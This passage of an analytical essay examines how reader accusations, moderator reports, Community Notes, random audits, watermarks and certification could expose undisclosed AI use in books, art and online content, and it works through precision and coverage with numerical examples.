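Westenberg argues that a false accusation can end a writer's career and harm their mental health, while missing a real case of AI use results only in "a book sitting on a shelf". That understates the harm of undisclosed AI use. Buyers may pay for a book they would not have bought if they had known how it was made, and human authors compete for those buyers, especially in self-published genre fiction, where AI text is common. The r/Art moderator who spoke to Vice defended the ban on similar grounds, saying that people can produce AI pictures so quickly that they would soon crowd out everything else. Moran also worried about what AI would do to artists.

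Artists may also need to make accusations to defend their own work. Plagiarism Today reports that Robert Santora, who had painted covers for novels by Sandra Brown, sued Hachette in June 2023, alleging that it had used AI to alter his art for new editions. Some accusations also prove right, including those about Tor's cover for *This Crown Will Not Rule Me* and K.C. Crowne's *Dark Obsession*.

The earlier formula for a publisher's decision also applies to an accuser's. If *F* is the harm from publicly accusing an honest person and *M* is the harm from staying silent about AI use, an accusation is justified only when the probability of AI use exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). When *F* is ten times *M*, that threshold is 91%. A chatbot's reply left in a book could justify a public accusation, since it raised the probability to 99% in the earlier example, but an expert artist's unsupported opinion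 would not, since it raised a 10% probability to only 31%. A private question to the publisher does an honest artist much less harm. If *F* for such a question is a quarter of *M*, the threshold is 20%, so the expert's opinion is enough to justify asking.

False accusations can also protect people who did use AI, because they make every accusation weaker evidence. Suppose readers accuse half of the books that involve AI and 1% of those that don't. If a book has a 10% chance of involving AI before it is accused, an accusation raises that chance to 85%. If readers become more suspicious and accuse 10% of the books that don't involve AI, but still only half of those that do, an accusation raises it to only 36%. An author who had used AI could then deny it and truthfully say that many honest authors had been accused too.

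A publisher that ignored all accusations because some are false would miss the ones it could check. Racism may have motivated some of Thélyson Orélien's accusers, as he suggested, but that would not explain the AI tags in his working files, which Boréal found only because it eventually checked.

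## Using audience reports as an oversight channel

Readers' suspicions about Thélyson Orélien's novel led his publisher to check the working files, but only indirectly, through an anonymous account on X, several journalists and a prize jury. An oversight channel would give people who suspect undisclosed AI involvement a regular and more direct way to report it to someone who can check the report and act on it.

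A good channel must bring in reports of a useful share of undisclosed AI involvement, and enough of those reports must be accurate to make them worth checking. It must also work quickly, give the accused a fair hearing and withstand organised false reports. Confirmed reports should lead to a consequence, such as a label, a correction or a refund.

### How public accusations measure up

Most audiences now rely on public accusations, which meet few of these requirements. Coverage can be close to zero. The Zurich researchers reported that nobody on r/changemyview publicly questioned whether AI had written their comments. Precision is very high when an accuser has found a chatbot's reply in a book and low when the accuser merely dislikes the style. Speed also varies. Readers exposed the *Chicago Sun-Times* list of invented books within two days, but Hachette cancelled *Shy Girl* about nine months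 after the Reddit post.

Accusers don't have to hear the other side. The moderators of r/Art, for example, turned down Ben Moran's offer of a layered file. Organised attacks are also easy. The forum users who lowered the rating of *Darkhollow Academy: Year 2* could point to a real chatbot reply, but a group could also lower the rating of a human-written book.

Accusations of AI use have had inconsistent consequences. Some authors have lost contracts over unresolved accusations, but Dibia found no sign that accusations affected a bestseller's rank on Amazon. The 20 books with at least one accusation had a median rank of 5.5 on the bestseller lists, slightly better than the 7.0 of the 51 books without one, and chance could easily explain the difference. The most accused book still had 4.1 stars. The sample included only bestsellers, so it can't show whether accusations kept other books off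 the lists.

### Counting independent reports that cite evidence

Dibia proposes that booksellers use software to search their existing reviews for allegations of AI authorship. The software would count how many different people made the allegation about each book and classify the evidence they gave. It would flag a book only when several reviewers made the allegation and cited concrete evidence.

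Four books in Dibia's sample would have triggered the signal: two gardening titles and two self-published guides to generative AI. The certification guide would not have, despite the many accusations against it.

This would spare many authors an unsupported accusation, but the signal's precision is unknown. Because the software would examine only the reviews, two people could trigger it by agreeing to post that a real author didn't exist. A bookseller would therefore do better to treat the signal as a private prompt to investigate than to display it as a warning. Coverage would be poor for obscure books, since at least two buyers have to notice something and write about it.

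### Wikipedia's clean-up project

Wikipedia's volunteers have a procedure for every step from suspicion to removal. An editor who suspects a page can add a template that displays a banner and puts the page on a clean-up list. Editors gave no reason in 5,836 of the 11,882 cases that Morgenstern and colleagues collected, which left the people who wrote those pages with nothing specific to answer.

In August 2025, Wikipedia adopted a rule that lets administrators delete some AI-generated articles quickly, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies* says the rule applies when a page could only plausibly have come from a language model and apparently had no reasonable human review. Slashdot's summary of the 404 Media report lists two kinds of qualifying evidence. One is a leftover reply such as "Here is your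 Wikipedia article on", and the other is a false citation, which may name a nonexistent paper or an irrelevant one, such as beetle research in a computer science article. Administrators can then skip the usual week of discussion. Style cues such as em dashes and promotional language may not be the sole basis for deletion, according to *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*.

Wikipedia has a separate procedure for people who have added AI text to many pages. Its guideline *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content* lets editors remove a series of someone's contributions without reviewing each one. The contributor must meet at least one of four conditions: they are blocked for AI use, they have become inactive, they have disclosed AI use and agreed to the clean-up, or editors at a noticeboard have agreed that removal is appropriate. A blocked contributor must have had time to appeal,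 usually about a week. The contributions must also match the timing and pattern of edits that editors have judged very likely to be AI-generated.

If the contributor wrote nearly all of an article, an editor can propose deleting the whole page. If nobody objects within five days, an uninvolved administrator checks that the conditions are met and deletes the page. Anyone can restore the material by checking its sources, fixing any problems and taking responsibility for it.

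The right to restore is an unusually practical form of fair hearing because a defender doesn't have to prove who wrote the text. But it protects good material better than it protects reputations. An inactive contributor may never learn of the accusation, and restoring an article doesn't clear its author of having used AI.

The procedure also takes a lot of volunteers' time. *Discussion report* (2025), in Wikipedia's newspaper The Signpost, says that misuse of language models, or accusations of it, featured in a significant share of recent disputes over editors' conduct. In one, an editor complained of harassment by people who kept alleging AI use, and the allegation proved correct. Using a model was not against policy at the time, but most participants objected to the editor's repeated denials.

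Wiki Education, a non-profit that brings students and other newcomers to Wikipedia, checks text in a way that avoids some of these disputes. According to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), it runs participants' edits through Pangram and treats a flag as a reason to look closer. Staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask the participant to quote the source passage that supports each claim. Participants who can do this may keep the text. The share of new content that Pangram flagged rose steadily after ChatGPT appeared, then fell to just above 10% after Wiki Education introduced its guidance and checks in 2025. Some participants may have learned to disguise AI text, and Wiki Education acknowledges that it has no good way to assess how much Pangram misses.

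### Forum moderators and their rules

Volunteer moderators on Reddit receive reports and decide what to remove from their forums. *Dataset reveals how Reddit communities are adapting to AI* (Stanley, 2025) describes a Cornell Tech study of more than 300,000 forums. In the study, the number of forums with rules on AI more than doubled between July 2023 and November 2024. These rules were most common in forums about art and celebrities, and large forums were more likely to have them.

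The effect of a report depends on the forum's rules. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) found that some forums ban AI-generated work, while others require a label or limit how often members can post it, for example to once a week. r/aiArt forbids members from questioning whether an image was made with AI. This protects artists from harassment, but it also prevents members from using the forum to report suspected AI use.

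A rule doesn't give moderators a way to find out who is breaking it. Elmas cites research showing that moderators often lack reliable software and depend on their community's rules of thumb and laborious checking. They can decide quickly, but an accused member usually has to appeal to the same moderators, as Moran did.

The forum RealOrAI adds a useful safeguard by requiring anyone who calls an item AI-generated to explain why. A moderator who relied on such a community would still get many false alarms. In Elmas's data, the forum did best overall with videos, where it caught 18 of 21 made with AI but wrongly flagged eight of 23 real ones. Although members had joined the forum to look for AI, only 309 of 898 challenges attracted enough comments for a pooled verdict within 12 hours.

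### Requiring agreement across a divide

In Community Notes, on the social network X, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and X shows it to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, explain that this method replaced simple majority rule in March 2022.

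In simplified form, the software fits each rating to

rating = *μ* + *g* + *h* + *v* × *s*,

where *μ* is the average rating, *g* is the rater's general generosity, *h* is the note's helpfulness, *v* is the rater's viewpoint and *s* is the note's slant. The software infers viewpoints from how people rated earlier notes. If one camp likes a note and the other dislikes it, the slant accounts for the difference and *h* stays low.

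Suppose 1,000 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 100 have a viewpoint of −1. The average rating is 0.5, where 1 means helpful, and nobody is unusually generous.

| Note | Larger camp calls it helpful | Smaller camp calls it helpful | All raters | Slant *s* | Helpfulness *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 83% | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.3 |

A majority vote would favour note A because the larger camp likes it, whereas Community Notes would favour note B. A political group that falsely called its opponents' videos AI-generated would therefore struggle to get a note displayed, however many members it had. The title of *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) indicates that this protection is incomplete.

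This design doesn't protect against mistakes that both camps share. If left-wing and right-wing raters all believe that frozen rotor blades are a sign of AI, they will agree that a real photograph of a helicopter is AI-generated, and the algorithm will give their agreement extra weight. To correct such errors, the algorithm would have to look for agreement between people who detect AI in different ways, such as one who examines the lighting and one who traces the original photograph.

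Volunteers use notes to identify AI. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) found references to AI in about 11% of notes but in fewer than 1% of the posts they accompanied, so readers of those notes often learned something the poster had not told them. The figures don't measure how often the notes were right about AI, and because they leave out posts without notes, they don't measure what share of AI posts volunteers identified.

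Speed is a difficulty. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* cites evidence that the time raters take to reach a verdict on a note strongly affects how much the note can limit a post's spread. Raters also have more notes to judge. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of submitted notes grew 1.59-fold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. The total number of ratings therefore rose by only about 3% (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03).

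AI now writes some of the Community Notes on X. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes a system in which versions of the model Grok draft notes, other software rejects weak drafts, and the AI writer can try again after one hour and three hours if a note has not been approved. People's ratings still decide which notes X displays, so faster drafting doesn't remove the shortage of raters.

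A successful note has a mild consequence, since the post stays up with the note beneath it. It is also reversible, because X keeps counting ratings, and *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that a displayed note can lose its helpful status and disappear. A false note is therefore easier to correct than a wrongly cancelled book contract, although people who saw the note may not return to find it gone.

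### Why reports need random audits beside them

Suppose a bookseller has 100,000 titles, of which 20,000 involve undisclosed AI. Over a year, readers report 2% of the AI-involved titles and 0.05% of the 80,000 human-written ones. The bookseller receives 400 true reports and 40 false ones, so precision is 91% (400/440) and coverage is 2%.

The reports are well worth checking, since ten out of every 11 reported titles have undisclosed AI involvement, compared with one in five titles picked at random. But another 19,600 such titles go unreported, and the bookseller can't tell how many there are from the reports, because the same 440 reports could have come from a market with far more or far fewer of them.

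| Titles with undisclosed AI | True reports | False reports | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 400 | 40 | 91% | 8% |
| 20,000 | 400 | 40 | 91% | 2% |
| 40,000 | 400 | 40 | 91% | 1% |

To find out which row is correct, the bookseller could pick 1,000 titles at random and ask all their authors for process evidence. If the check were accurate, it would find about 200 that involved AI, and the estimate would usually fall between 17.5% and 22.5% of the market. The bookseller could then calculate that 400 true reports amounted to about 2% of the total. The draw has to be random because a second list of suspicious titles would bring back the main weakness of capture–recapture, since both lists would tend to miss careful users.

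An audit also helps to interpret changes in the number of reports. If reports doubled the next year, a second audit could help show whether there were more AI books or readers had become more suspicious.

Random audits are less suitable for deciding whom to punish, because they examine far more honest people. If the check wrongly condemned 5% of honest authors, it would condemn two of the 40 whom readers had falsely reported, but 40 of the 800 honest authors in the audit. Unless the bookseller corrected for this error rate, it would also overestimate AI use, at about 24%.

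Checking takes time too. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes a scan of 3,078 new articles, of which Pangram flagged 178. Staff probably spent far longer cleaning up the flagged articles than the contributors had spent creating them.

An organised campaign of false reports would add to that work. If a group filed 1,000 false reports against human authors in the invented market, precision would fall from 91% to 28%. A bookseller could quickly reject many of these reports by requiring each one to cite a passage, picture or source, though the group could still make up plausible evidence.

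### What can settle a report

A report needs proof before it leads to a penalty, and the author's own declaration is one possible source. Since September 2023, Amazon has required self-publishing authors to declare AI-generated content, but not "AI-assisted" work. Dibia notes that the company relies on authors' word and does not show the declarations to buyers. Readers therefore can't tell whether the author has already disclosed what they are reporting. Amazon could check, and reports would be most useful for books whose authors had declared nothing.

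Article 50 of the EU's AI Act imposes wider duties. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, explain that these generally apply from August 2, 2026, with four more months for systems already on the market. Companies that provide generative AI must put machine-readable marks in its output. People and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must visibly disclose that they used it. The Act defines deepfakes as realistic but false images, audio or video of existing people, places or events.

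Disclosure is also required for AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, but Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, notes an exception for text under human review and editorial responsibility. People acting in a personal, non-professional capacity are exempt from the visible disclosure duties. Together, these limits probably exclude most of the works that audiences have argued about. A horror novel is not public-interest information, a newspaper essay normally has an editor, and a painted fantasy cover is unlikely to pass for a photograph of a real event.

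A draft code of practice for Article 50 proposes one icon for fully AI-generated content and another for human work that AI has partly modified. Two icons would be more useful to readers than a single "AI" label, although Sekwenz points out that the boundary between minor assistance and modification is still unclear.

Social media platforms still fail to label much of the AI-generated content they should. Rijsbosch and colleagues had experts examine 500 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube on subjects where deception could do serious harm. The platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the experts identified. The researchers also uploaded output from ten AI tools. The platforms labelled 61% of the uploads that contained standard provenance signals, and they commonly stripped the signals out afterwards. An outside investigator who later downloads such a post may find no signals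 to check.

Content credentials, one kind of signal, are cryptographically signed data attached to a file that can record which camera or program produced it and how it was later edited. Some Google, Canon, Sony and Leica cameras add them. They can help an honest photographer answer an accusation, but the Reuters Institute notes that most online images don't have them and that a screenshot normally loses them. Someone can also photograph an AI-generated picture with a camera that adds credentials, and the new file will correctly record that it came from a camera.

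Watermarks, such as the invisible mark that OpenAI plans for its text in Europe, are harder to lose because they are part of the content. Google's SynthID, which OpenAI has also adopted for images, survives a screenshot. A watermark in a picture is good evidence that a participating company's model made or edited it, but the absence of one proves little. Attackers can also remove or forge watermarks. In tests that Elmas cites, those who knew how a marking system worked succeeded more than 80% of the time. Forgery is particularly worrying for a reporting system because an accuser could add a mark to a human artist's picture and then report it.

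Certification starts from the claim that a person made the work. Besides running detectors, the company ProudlyHuman verifies applicants' contact details, requires a declaration that any AI use was minimal and checks that the published version matches the one it tested. Readers can challenge a certificate, but the company discusses the complaint with them before acting. Its founder, Alan Finkel, told the Reuters Institute that such complaints are the only way it would learn that someone had cheated. ProudlyHuman's competitors include the No AI Movement, which offers a free declaration and a paid audit. Certification doesn't help to judge the many authors who never apply, and a certificate that relies on detectors can repeat their mistakes.

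Process evidence has the widest reach because it can cover any medium and any model. It can also show how much AI contributed, which a watermark can't. But some honest authors have no such evidence, and cheats can fabricate it. To be fair, whoever runs the channel would have to tell authors in advance which records to keep and accept that some cases will stay unsettled.

### Whether reports will stay useful

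Supporters of using audience reports argue that only audiences are present everywhere AI text and images appear, and that their reports don't need to prove anything as long as they prompt an investigation. Several cases support this. Artists' comments led Tor to check a cover that had passed the publisher's own precautions, and ICLR authors' complaints led to a scan of all the conference's reviews.

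European data suggest that audiences play a smaller part on large platforms. Under EU law, platforms must file a statement when they restrict content. Sekwenz examined 153 million statements filed under "synthetic media" by April 2026 and found that platforms had acted on their own initiative in 98% of cases, while formal notices from users prompted only a marginal share. However, Meta's Facebook, Instagram and Threads filed about 98% of the statements, so the finding mostly reflects one company. The statements also leave out reports that led to no action, and platforms may have restricted synthetic media for reasons other than AI involvement.

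Opponents expect better models to remove the cues that readers rely on, leaving accusations that mainly enforce a community's tastes. Readers tend to suspect writing that doesn't suit its setting, and Morgenstern and colleagues warn that detection software can enforce the norms of the communities whose text it was trained on. A channel that forwarded readers' suspicions to moderators could enforce a community's norms on a larger scale.

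Wikipedia offers some evidence that cues change before they disappear. More than two-thirds of the flagged articles in Wiki Education's scan contained claims that their cited sources didn't support, even though the sources were real and seemed relevant. Readers could have found these errors by reading the sources, but not by only checking that they existed. Reading them takes much longer, and models that cite sources accurately would leave no such errors to find.

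Elmas found that the overall accuracy of the RealOrAI forum did not fall significantly, which counts against the idea that the cues in images and video had already vanished by spring 2026. The forum's members did grow more suspicious, as the opposing side would expect.

Suppose cues became rarer in the invented market, and readers reported only 0.2% of the 20,000 AI titles instead of 2%, while still reporting 0.05% of the human ones. The bookseller would then receive 40 true reports and 40 false ones, and precision would drop from 91% to 50%. Requiring strong evidence might cut the false reports to four and restore the 91%, provided that it didn't also exclude true ones. Even then, 19,960 of the AI titles would go unreported.
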